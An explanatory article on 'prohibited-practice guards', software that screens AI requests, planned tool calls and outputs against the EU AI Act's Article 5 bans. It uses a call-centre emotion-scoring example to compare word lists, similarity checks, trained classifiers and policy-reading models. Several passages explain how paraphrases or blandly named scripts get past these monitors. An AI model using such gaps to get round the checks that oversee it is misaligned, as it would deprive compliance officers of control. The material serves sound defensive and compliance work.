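# Prohibited-practice guards in software: screening for manipulation and surveillance before execution

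## Prohibited practices and the software that screens for them

A prohibited-practice guard is software that inspects a request to an AI system, the system's output, or an action it is about to take, and can stop a banned use before it takes effect. Suppose a call centre uses an AI assistant to summarise customer calls, and a supervisor asks it to go through this week's recordings, score each employee's mood from the sound of their voice, and rank the team from calmest to angriest. The assistant has the recordings and could produce the ranking. But the guard, a separate program, checks the request before it reaches the assistant and finds that it mentions staff and voice recordings and asks for emotional states. The guard holds the request and forwards it to the company's compliance officer with a note of what it matched.

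The supervisor's request may be illegal in the European Union, where the 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. *Prohibited practices*, an overview from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a nearly identical example, in which call centres use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. The guard in the story holds the request for a person to review instead of rejecting it, because the ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes and does not cover physical states such as fatigue. A supervisor worried about exhausted staff might write a very similar request.

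### The path from request to effect

A user or another program sends a request to the AI system. The system's model then either writes an answer or proposes a tool call, a structured instruction for other software to do something such as query a database, run a script or send an email. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may propose another call. This can repeat many times before the model writes something for a person to read.

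A guard can sit at three points along that path:

- An **input screen** examines what a user or another program sends to the system.
- A **planned-action check** examines a proposed tool call or program step before it runs.
- An **output screen** examines what the system produces before anyone receives it.

At each point the guard can allow the case, hold it for review, or block it.

The position of a check matters because later checks generally have more evidence but can prevent less, which is the main reason to run more than one. If the supervisor had written only "run the usual quality script on folder 14 and update the team file", an input screen would find nothing to flag. A planned-action check would have more evidence, since the proposed step might call a voice-analysis function, read a folder of staff recordings and write to personnel records. If that check missed the analysis because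 the function had a bland name, an output screen could still detect a table of employees' names and irritability scores. By then the system would already have inferred the emotions, so the output screen could keep the scores from the supervisor but could not undo the analysis.

### The ten prohibitions

A prohibited practice is a use or supply of an AI system that a law bans outright. In the AI Act the bans are in Article 5. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025:

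- **(a)** manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and do, or probably will do, significant harm;
- **(b)** harmfully exploiting the vulnerabilities of people such as children, people with disabilities or people in precarious circumstances;
- **(c)** social scoring, meaning rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did;
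- **(d)** predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- **(e)** building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV;
- **(f)** inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- **(g)** sorting individuals by biometric data to infer such things as ethnicity, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
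- **(h)** identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, which began to apply on 2 December 2026:

- **(ba)** generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
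- **(bb)** generating or altering child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, for instance for police investigating a crime.

Each of these labels stands for a ban with several conditions, and a case must meet all of them. The bans also cover practices, not technologies, which is the first conclusion of *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. A program that is banned from scoring a call-centre worker's anger may be lawful in a therapist's office, so a guard can't work just by matching software against a list of forbidden programs. Most systems that avoid a ban through an exception fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which allows the use but imposes heavier duties.

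### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

Article 5 covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it, except that the ban on real-time identification by law enforcement covers only use. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for purely personal, non-professional activity. In the opening case, the company that sells the assistant is the provider and the call centre is the deployer. A vendor in California is still a provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the rules cover providers established inside or outside the Union.

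A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states for it. A vendor that markets "agent mood analytics" to call centres has stated a purpose that Article 5 bans, and it may be in breach before any customer switches the product on. Article 5 also covers vendors of general assistants, even though they have stated no such purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the European Commission, in its guidelines on the original eight bans, applies them to general-purpose systems too and considers that providers should not release systems "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. The Commission also interprets "use" to include misuse, so a call centre could not defend mood scoring by pointing out that the manual never mentioned it.

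According to the guidelines, how much each party must do depends on who in the chain is best placed to prevent the harm. This affects who should run a guard. A vendor that hosts the assistant on its own servers can examine every request, tool call and output, but may not know whether the voices in folder 14 belong to customers or staff. The call centre does know, and if it runs the software on its own machines, it may be the only party able to screen anything.

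The law is less clear for a call centre that builds its own mood scorer. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or goes into service. But the guidelines count "in-house development or deployment" as putting a system into service, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers hard to reconcile with the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on the centre's own staff probably would not qualify.

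### Fines and enforcers

A breach of Article 5 carries a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the preceding year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds 500 million euros.

Who would fine the call centre or its vendor depends on who built the underlying model. Each member state designates national market surveillance authorities, which have had power to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. With some sectoral exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models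 under the microscope* (2026), which outlines the regime that began on 2 August 2026.

A national authority supervises both the vendor and the call centre if the vendor built its assistant on another firm's model. If the model's developer sells the assistant itself, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the national authority still supervises the call centre because it is an unrelated deployer. Member states may divide the work further. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would make the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for emotion recognition at work and the Central Bank responsible for the regulated financial sector, and would assign other parts to the media and data protection regulators.

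The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that an operator ignores a decision or obstructs an inspection. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities about breaches of the new bans or go directly to court.

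No Article 5 decision appears to have become public by early December 2026, though a minor one could have gone unreported because enforcement is spread over so many national bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the first year of the bans in early 2026 and found that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action on prohibited practices. The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes requests for information to developers of general-purpose models about safety, transparency and copyright, not an Article 5 case. On 2 December, the first day of the ban on "nudification" tools, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It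 had used the same law in January to open an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot.

People who write a guard's rules therefore have no decided cases to copy. Their main aid is the European Commission's guidance. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. Guidance on the two new bans is still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

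### Guards, refusals, permissions and questionnaires

A guard is separate software around a model. Refusal training, which developers apply to many models, changes the model itself so that it tends to decline harmful requests. A user cannot always tell which of the two produced a refusal. An operator can change a guard's rules without retraining the model, or keep the same rules after switching to another model. But someone who obtains a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere leaves the guard behind, while the trained refusals remain in the copy unless someone trains them away. Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union, includes refusal training, runtime prompt guardrails (checks on requests while the system operates) and content filtering as separate items among its examples of safeguards for the new bans.

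Access control determines who may open which data or use which tool. The supervisor in the opening case passes every such check, because call-centre supervisors are supposed to listen to recordings. The guard reacted to how she proposed to use them. Tight permissions still help, since an assistant cannot score recordings it cannot open, but they would also prevent it from summarising calls, which is its job.

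A company fills in a compliance questionnaire before launch, so its answers describe how it plans to use the system. The call centre could have answered every question honestly by saying that the assistant summarises calls and infers no emotions. Those answers became incomplete months later, when the supervisor typed one new sentence. A guard can catch that change because it examines cases as they arise. But the questionnaire can collect facts that seldom appear in a request, such as why the company wants the data and what will happen to employees with bad scores. Whether Article 5 applies often depends on such facts, so it would be a mistake to drop the questionnaire because a guard is running.

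### Law and usage policy

Companies that supply AI systems have bans of their own. A usage policy is a set of conditions that customers accept, and a supplier can enforce it by refusing requests or closing accounts. These policies often go further than the law. A supplier might forbid emotion scoring of anybody, anywhere, where Article 5 covers only work and education. It might forbid a private individual to run face searches on strangers, although the AI Act's duties for deployers do not reach purely personal activity at all. (The provider of the face-search tool still has duties under the Act, and other laws may well apply to the individual.)

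A guard may therefore enforce a policy, a law, or both, and a block alone does not show which. A supplier can change its policy at any time or exempt a trusted customer, such as a university that studies emotion in speech, but it cannot exempt anyone from Article 5. Each rule should be labeled with its source. If the guard's log records only "prohibited use", the compliance officer does not know whether to ask the supplier for permission or call a lawyer, and anyone who counts the blocks will overstate how often people tried to break the law.

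The line between policy and law is less clear for the two newest bans, because a provider's safeguards are part of the legal test and the amendment's recital mentions usage restrictions as one possible safeguard. The Irish law firm William Fry points out in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that usage restrictions are only one of several measures the recital lists, and infers that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

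## Which parts of a legal prohibition software can observe

A lawyer judging the call-centre supervisor's request would test each condition of the ban on inferring emotions separately. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out each ban from (b) to (h) as a numbered list of cumulative conditions, all of which must hold for the ban to apply. The lists for social scoring and crime prediction have three conditions, and those for biometric categorisation and real-time identification have five. Even when a ban does not apply, another law, such as data protection or employment law, may forbid the same conduct.

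Supply or use of the system is a condition that recurs throughout Article 5. A guard on a live system can easily detect use, because an incoming request is itself evidence of it. But the guard has nothing to examine until a customer switches the product on, even where the sale alone breaches Article 5.

The remaining conditions are harder to observe. A guard has access to requests, outputs, proposed tool calls and whatever records the operator keeps. It can observe a condition only if that material would differ depending on whether the condition holds.

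### Five kinds of condition

The European Commission does not group the conditions across bans, but they fall into five kinds:

- **Technique** is what the system does to people or their data. Untargeted scraping is a technique, and so is sorting people one by one instead of estimating the make-up of a crowd.
- **Data used** is the material the system works on. The ban on biometric categorisation covers conclusions from a face or a way of walking, but not from a scarf or a cross.
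- **Setting** is where the practice happens and in what relationship. The ban on real-time identification covers a concert venue but not an online chat room.
- **Purpose** is what the system or its user aims at. A bank that assesses customers to protect its own money generally falls outside the crime-prediction ban. A company that predicts who will commit trafficking offences, at the request of the police, may fall inside it.
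- **Effect or harm** is what happens to people as a result. Exploiting a child's vulnerability breaches ban (b) only if it aims to distort someone's behaviour, or does so, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Few of the bans have all five. Manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, bans (a) to (c), depend on what happens to people. Bans (d) to (h) have no separate harm condition, so an employer who infers anger from staff voices breaches (f) even if nobody is harmed. Guards can check technique and data much better under these bans, but purpose becomes the main difficulty. The European Commission describes (d) to (h) as linked to a very specific purpose. It concedes that providers may have limited means of preventing these practices and may have to rely mainly on instructions, human oversight and restrictions on use.

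Exceptions are also a problem, because they make a breach depend on something being absent. To confirm a breach of (f), a guard would have to establish that no medical or safety reason exists. The word "solely" in the crime-prediction ban creates the same difficulty, since the ban covers only risk assessments based on nothing but a profile or personality traits. The same request, listing a man's nationality, debts and type of car, could come from police who have nothing else on him or from a detective who also has a witness statement in a paper file.

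### Where evidence of each condition appears

The table sorts the conditions of the original eight bans by where evidence of them can be found. A single message is one request or one output. Deployment records are the operator's files on the installation, such as the customer's identity, the data sources and tools the system connects to, and the purpose stated in the contract. The placements are judgements about an ordinary system, and an operator with unusually good records would have evidence for some entries in the last column.

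| Ban | In a single message | In deployment records | Only over time | In none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | A false claim or a pressure tactic | An instruction to maximise sales or engagement | Repeated steering of one person | Whether the technique changed the person's behaviour; whether significant harm is likely |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | A user's stated age, disability or debts | A product for children; advertising aimed at poor postcodes | Dares or rewards that escalate | Whether significant harm has followed or is likely |
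| (c) Social scoring | A request to rate or rank people | Where the data came from; which decisions use the score | Behaviour data that accumulates; later reuse of a score | Whether the treatment is justified and proportionate |
| (d) Crime prediction | A request to predict whether someone will offend | The traits or facts that the model takes as input; a police customer | Whether reviewers ever depart from the score | Whether an investigator already had verifiable facts |
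| (e) Face scraping | An instruction to collect faces | A list of specific targets, or none; a face-search index | Small collections that add up to a general one | What the collector does with the images elsewhere |
| (f) Emotion inference | A request for emotions; voice, face or text as input | A workplace or school; staff or customers as the subjects | Use of the results in appraisals | Whether a medical or safety use is strictly necessary |
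| (g) Biometric categorisation | A request to infer race, religion or politics from faces | Whether the system labels a dataset or sorts individuals | Usually nothing further | Whether the operator acquired the dataset lawfully |
| (h) Real-time identification | A request to match a face against a watchlist | Live camera feeds and their locations; a police customer | How long and how widely the search runs | Whether the search is strictly necessary for a permitted objective |

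Some entries in the last column are facts held outside the system, such as those in the detective's paper file. A police force could scan the file and connect it to the system. But whether a penalty is proportionate is a judgement about fairness, which more data would not settle.

Software cannot fully observe harm, because assessing it takes judgement as well as facts that the software lacks. The European Commission considers the scale and intensity of a harm, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the affected people are. The harm need not have happened yet, as long as significant harm is "reasonably likely". One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. A guard could detect the dares in the toy's outputs, take the users' age from the product record and track how much riskier the dares became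 over a week. Anyone who read that log would foresee an injury. But a guard could compile a similar log for a fitness game that sets children steadily harder exercises, and telling the two products apart requires predicting what will happen in the children's homes.

### Emotion recognition, condition by condition

Apart from the conditions on supply and use, the ban on inferring emotions has four conditions: the system infers an emotion, it does so from biometric data, the inference takes place at work or in education, and there is no medical or safety reason for it.

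Article 5(1)(f) does not contain the words "biometric data". In its guidelines, the European Commission takes them from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on such systems. The guidelines are not binding and a court could disagree, so this condition is less certain than the other three.

The ban covers emotion inference at work only when it uses biometric data. If the supervisor gives the assistant her team's written chats with customers and asks which agents sound irritated, the assistant would be inferring emotions at work with no medical or safety reason, but without biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from faces, voices and ways of walking, but not from the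 content of a sentence, so text-only sentiment analysis falls outside the ban.

Suppose the software also logs the agents' typing rhythm and uses it to judge their mood. The European Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric, so the ban would apply. A guard could distinguish the two cases by checking which kinds of data the system was using, but not by examining the chat transcript alone, which would be the same in both.

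Driver fatigue detection fails a different condition of the ban, because it doesn't infer emotions. A haulage company points a camera at its drivers and sounds an alarm when their eyelids droop. The data are biometric and a lorry cab is a workplace, but the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. The ban therefore doesn't apply, and the company doesn't need the safety exception.

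If the same camera reported boredom, it would need the exception. On the European Commission's reading, an employer may measure boredom only where a lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals, and may not then use the results to assess performance. Systems that detect burnout or depression at work remain illegal, even though both sound medical. "Tired", "bored" and "burnt out" have similar meanings in ordinary speech, and a camera might record much the same face for all three, so a guard that relied on the name of an output field would depend on which word the developer chose. Observing an expression is also treated differently from inferring an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but software that concludes from the smiles that they are happy is recognising emotion.

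The setting can be just as hard to establish from content. Article 5(1)(f) forbids a call centre to track its employees' anger by voice but allows it to track its customers'. One recording contains both voices, so a guard has to know which audio channel is the employee's, and that depends on how the telephone system is configured. The ban also covers a language-learning app that recognises emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if a person uses it independently, and the learner's messages can be identical in both cases. "Workplace" includes volunteers, contractors and job applicants.

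The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. It takes therapeutic use to mean the use of medical devices with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. It takes safety to mean protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. The use must also be strictly necessary, and one suggested safeguard is a written expert opinion obtained beforehand. A guard can look up a CE mark in a device register and check that an opinion is on file, but it can't determine whether a less intrusive method would have served the same purpose, which is part of the necessity test.

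A call centre may also use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided that the results don't go to anyone responsible for HR and can't affect appraisals or promotion. On the day of the training session, this looks the same as the illegal version, because the difference depends on where the results go in the following months.

### Social scoring and the origin of the data

Detecting a score is not enough to identify prohibited social scoring, because the ban has two conditions besides supply or use. First, the system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Second, the score must lead, or be capable of leading, to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

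An ordinary credit score comes close to meeting all the conditions of the EU's social-scoring ban. A number, a ranking or a label can count as a score. In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that estimating how likely a person is to repay is profiling under data protection law. The European Commission considers that such profiling may also be an evaluation under the ban. A low score can lead to a refused loan, which is unfavourable treatment.

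Yet the ban does not cover the lender if it bases the score on income, expenses and other financial circumstances relevant to credit, and complies with consumer protection law. The data and the decision belong to the same context, and a customer who is refused a loan is refused for a reason related to repayment.

The result changes when data move from one organisation to another. In a European Commission example of prohibited social scoring, an insurer obtains spending and other financial information from a bank, although the information is irrelevant to eligibility for life insurance. An AI system then uses it to recommend a refusal or a higher premium. The result would probably be the same if the bank sent a finished score instead of the underlying data, because the ban can apply to a score that one organisation produces and another uses.

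A guard would observe similar processing at the lender and the insurer. Each system runs named people and bank records through a model that returns a rating, and each produces decisions that go against some of those people. The two differ in how the source of the data relates to the setting where the decision is made. Data lineage, a record of where a dataset originated and how it has moved since, can show that relation if the record survives the transfer. A guard at the bank might detect an export to an insurer but would have no information about the premiums. A guard at the insurer could examine the premiums, but the bank records might arrive in a file with a name such as "customer_features", which doesn't show where they came from.

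Even with a complete record of where data came from, someone would still have to decide what counts as "unrelated". The European Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment, which considers the purpose of the evaluation and the contexts the data came from. It adds that people usually could not reasonably expect their data to be reused in an unrelated context. In another of its examples, a car insurer raises a driver's premium after a device in the car records speeding, which is lawful scoring if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Those data also moved, from the car to the pricing department, but speeding is obviously connected to car insurance. A rule that flagged all personal data from outside the pricing department would catch both insurers.

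In some sectors, legislators have already specified some of what software can check. EU consumer credit law specifies which kinds of financial information are relevant to creditworthiness, and forbids lenders to use information from social networks or special categories of personal data, such as health and religion. A lender's guard could compare the model's input fields with a list based on these rules, and a field that came from a social media profile would strongly suggest a violation.

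No such list exists for disproportionate treatment, the other ground for the ban. The European Commission's example is a municipality that scores residents for trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who score badly, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. A guard could find the library records and the withdrawn benefits in the same system, but deciding whether the penalty was excessive requires a judgment about how serious the residents' behaviour was.

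### What each signal can stand for

A signal is an observable fact that makes a prohibited practice more likely. The simplest kind is a **word** or phrase, such as "mood", "angriest" or "scrape". Words can indicate the technique, because people usually name what they want done, and sometimes the stated purpose. But a word list misses requests that are phrased differently. According to the European Commission, an employer can't escape the emotion ban by referring to an angry "attitude", but that wording might well get past a word list. Bundesnetzagentur notes that the Commission's guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since July 2025, which gives rule-writers a legal vocabulary in each language, though supervisors don't write in those terms.

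A guard can also test for **meaning**, the request a text expresses however it is worded. "Which of my team sounds close to snapping?" calls for the same inference as the supervisor's original message without naming an emotion. A test for meaning is a proxy for the same conditions as a test for words, but it handles paraphrase better. It can also detect a claimed purpose, such as "for the safety review", but cannot verify it.

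The **data type** is the kind of material the system receives, such as text, audio, face images, keystroke timings or bank transactions. It serves as a proxy for the prohibition's data condition and is harder to disguise than wording, since a system can't analyse a voice without some representation of the sound. But a recording is not automatically biometric data, because the Act's definition depends on the technical processing it undergoes. For example, one assistant can transcribe a call and another can score anger from the same audio file.

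The **function called**, meaning the tool or program step that the system is about to run, gives some evidence of the technique being used. A call to a voice-emotion analyser or a face-matching service is close to direct evidence. The evidence is weaker when one general-purpose model does everything, because the same function might take in a recording and return a transcript, a summary or a ranking of employees by how angry they sound.

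**Deployment metadata** is recorded information about an installation, such as the customer's industry, the user's job, a camera's location, or the purpose declared at sign-up. It is usually the best evidence of the setting, and often the only evidence of purpose that doesn't depend on what a user chooses to type. But it goes out of date, and a vendor may never have it. The European Commission accepts that this can happen with general-purpose systems that can infer emotions.

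**History** is the record of earlier requests, outputs and actions. It serves as a proxy for conditions that involve duration, such as evaluation "over a certain period of time", and for practices split into small steps. The European Commission would apply the ban to a company that scrapes faces one group at a time and ends up with functionally the same database as an indiscriminate scrape, even though each step might look targeted. History is also the closest a guard has to evidence of harm. A user may mention in the third week that their savings are gone, but a user who has been harmed may also stop using the system.

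A signal is therefore a proxy for some of the conditions, but never for all of them. Combining several signals gives limited help, because every condition has to hold. Suppose a guard's signals made each of the four emotion conditions 90% likely, and the four were independent. The chance that all of them held would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Ninety per cent is a high estimate for the last condition, since none of the six kinds of signal can show that no medical or safety reason exists. If that condition were only 50% likely, the chance would fall to about 36%. Ruling a case out is easier, because one failed condition is enough. For example, on the Commission's reading, the emotion ban does not cover a system that receives only typed text, with no timing data, whatever the supervisor asked for. A guard would still have to check that system against the other bans.

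## Screening requests and outputs

Guards commonly use one of four methods to turn signals into a decision to allow, hold or block: fixed rules, comparison with known examples, a classifier trained on many cases, or a language model that applies a written policy. Suppose the call-centre supervisor types "rank these staff by how stressed they sounded in yesterday's calls". The ban on inferring emotions at work probably covers this request if stress counts as an emotion rather than a physical state like fatigue, unless a medical or safety reason applies. All four methods could flag the request, but they fail on different variations of it.

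### Fixed rules and word lists

A rule-based guard compares the text with patterns that a person has written. It usually first converts the text to lower case and reduces words to their stems, so that "ranking" and "ranked" both match "rank". One rule might then flag any sentence that contains a word for scoring, a word for employees and a word for an emotion. The supervisor's request contains "rank", "staff" and "stressed", so the guard flags it if the rule's author listed "stressed" as an emotion word. The check is almost instant and costs almost nothing to run. It gives the same result every time, and the guard can log the exact rule that matched.

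The same rule would miss "who on the night shift is about to lose it? check the recordings", which contains none of the listed words. It would also flag "rank these staff by how many stressed customers they spoke to yesterday", although the ban does not cover customers' emotions. A longer word list would catch more requests like the first, but it would also wrongly flag more like the second.

Rule-writers also tend to drop the law's qualifications. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines questionnaires that classify an AI system under the Act from a user's answers to fixed questions. In one, ticking "real-time biometric identification" immediately produced the result "prohibited", although the ban covers only law enforcement. A private company could continue only by inaccurately ticking "none of the practices mentioned". The study suggests that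 some checkers treat the bans as broad red flags and leave out their conditions and exceptions, and a guard's rules can have the same fault.

Rules are more dependable when they test structured data instead of prose. For example, a rule that blocks a voice-emotion function whenever the audio channel belongs to an employee depends on the operator having labelled the channels correctly, but not on anyone's phrasing.

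### Similarity to known examples

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator stores the vectors of known prohibited requests. When a new request arrives, the guard converts it too and calculates how close it is to each stored example, often by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

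The result approaches 1 as the two vectors align, and the guard flags anything above a threshold. If the store contains "score each employee's mood from the sound of their voice", the supervisor's request should be close to it. The question about the night shift probably would be too, even though it shares hardly any words with the example. The operator can cover a new case by adding one entry, without retraining.

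But similarity in meaning is a poor guide to legal status. The harmless request about stressed customers is also about ranking staff, stress and calls, so it might score nearly as high as the prohibited one. Social media moderation gives some idea of how often this happens. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged and found the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar to them in meaning. Human reviewers judged 34.6% of the similar posts unsafe, against 2.7% of posts chosen at random. Similarity was a strong signal, but a guard that flagged all the similar posts would have wrongly flagged about two in three. These posts were a hard test because Bluesky's own system had already flagged the violations it could recognise.

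### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that gives a text a score, such as 0.91, for how likely it is to belong to a category. To build one, developers label thousands of examples as prohibited or permitted and adjust the model's parameters until its scores match the labels. They then choose a threshold for the score.

For the emotion ban, the prohibited examples would include many ways of asking for employees' moods. The permitted examples would include requests for customers' emotions, drowsiness alarms and text-only sentiment analysis. Given enough pairs that differ only in the fact that makes one request prohibited, a classifier can learn to distinguish requests about stressed staff from requests about stressed customers, which a word list or a similarity check can't do reliably. The classifier would probably give the supervisor's request a high score.

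OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the rule. It infers the rule from prohibited and permitted examples, and may infer the wrong one. If every prohibited example involved telephone calls, it might pass the same request about video meetings. It also gives no reason for its score.

Most ready-made guard models are classifiers for a fixed set of harm categories. *BARRED* (2026) describes such models, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, as fast and accurate on those categories but unable to apply a new policy without retraining. A guard trained mainly on hate, violence and self-harm would probably pass the supervisor's request, which is polite and mentions none of these. An operator who wants a classifier for Article 5 has to train one, and because there are no decided cases to learn from, most of the training examples would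 have to be synthetic, written by a language model.

### Models that read a written policy

The fourth method gives a language model the policy and the case and asks whether the case violates the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models for this purpose with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. The developer writes the policy, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning.

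A policy for the emotion ban would set out the ban's conditions and exceptions, give examples of what is and isn't prohibited, and specify what to do when a fact is missing. The model might apply it to the supervisor's request as follows. Stress counts as an emotion under the policy. "How they sound" refers to people's voices, which are biometric data once the system analyses them. "Staff" indicates a workplace. The message gives no medical or safety reason but doesn't rule one out, so the request is held for review.

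That result depends on how detailed the policy is. In the Bluesky study, models that received only the names and short definitions of the categories flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and improved accuracy. A one-line policy such as "block emotion recognition at work" would probably over-flag as much as a crude word list, at much greater expense.

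The following table compares each method's expected results on four messages. These results are estimates based on how the methods work, not test results.

| Message | Word list | Similarity | Trained classifier | Policy-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rank these staff by how stressed they sound in yesterday's calls" | Flags, if "stressed" is listed | Flags | Flags | Holds for review |
| "Who on the night shift is about to lose it? Check the recordings" | Misses | Probably flags | Flags, if trained on paraphrases | Probably holds for review |
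| "Rank these staff by how many stressed customers they spoke to yesterday" | Flags wrongly | Probably flags wrongly | Passes, if trained on similar permitted cases | Passes, if the policy excludes customers |
| "Run the usual quality script on folder 14 and update the team file" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

All four fail on the last message because the text contains no evidence of what the script does. Most current guard models couldn't check the recordings themselves either. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept only text, and a newer open model from NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, accepts text and a single image but no audio.

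### Trained classifier or policy reader

A rule is much easier to change with a policy reader. If the Commission's final guidance on the two new bans differs from the draft, the operator edits a document and the guard applies the new version to the next request. A trained classifier has to be retrained on new examples. Giving a fixed-category guard the new policy as text may not help. When Majumdar and colleagues gave a Llama Guard model Bluesky's full policy, it still did much worse than the general model Meta had built it from.

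Speed depends mostly on whether the model writes out its reasoning. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model applied a custom policy to text in about 33 milliseconds when it answered directly, compared with 44 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. A model that reads a custom policy can therefore be as fast as a conventional guard if it doesn't write out its reasoning. In NVIDIA's tests, writing out the reasoning did not improve accuracy overall, and Singh and colleagues recommend it mainly for audits and policy review.

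Screening with a leading commercial model is affordable for a call centre with a few hundred requests a day, but not for a large platform. Majumdar and colleagues spent between $17 and $63 to run such a model once over their 4,000 posts, or about 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, an internal relative of gpt-oss-safeguard, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing.

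Two designs try to keep the benefit of reasoning while writing less of it out. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that takes a list of policies with each request, predicts which will be hard to apply, and writes out its reasoning only for those. Given the ten Article 5 bans, such a guard might rule out eight with one word each and write out its reasoning for the other two. *LPG* (2026) moves the reasoning from written text into the model's internal calculations, which is faster but gives a reviewer less to read.

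The evidence on accuracy favours trained classifiers, at least where good training data exist. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger model was fully correct on 46.3% of cases and the smaller on 43.6%. These figures understate accuracy on each policy, because a single mistake on any policy made the whole case count as wrong. If each case involved ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would be right on all ten only about 46% of the time. Errors would compound in the same way for a guard applying the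 ten bans in Article 5.

Consistency is harder to compare. A trained classifier with fixed parameters gives essentially the same score to the same text, although retraining can change old decisions. A policy reader's decisions can vary with the model and the wording of the policy. In the Bluesky study, between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it received. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, also agreed on most posts. Where they disagreed, they tended to rely on different parts of the policy. For example, Gemma 4 often labelled a post as rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labelled the same post as safe and cited the exceptions. Article 5 has many exceptions, so two policy readers could easily disagree about the same request from the supervisor.

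The model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of what happened in such a case. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. A compliance officer can use the reasoning to find the relevant clause quickly, but should check it before filing it as the reason for the decision.

### Training a classifier from a written rule set

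Developers can also use a written policy to produce training data for a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that the AI company Anthropic built this way for its Claude models. Anthropic designed them to block information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that they would perform as well on the practices Article 5 prohibits.

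The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what content is restricted and what is permitted. For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry. The team used a language model without refusal training to write requests in every category, and then answers to them. They removed accidental refusals, then translated and paraphrased the rest to add variety. They trained one classifier to screen inputs and another to screen outputs, and included ordinary harmless text in the training data to keep false positives down. When the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain without collecting cases by hand.

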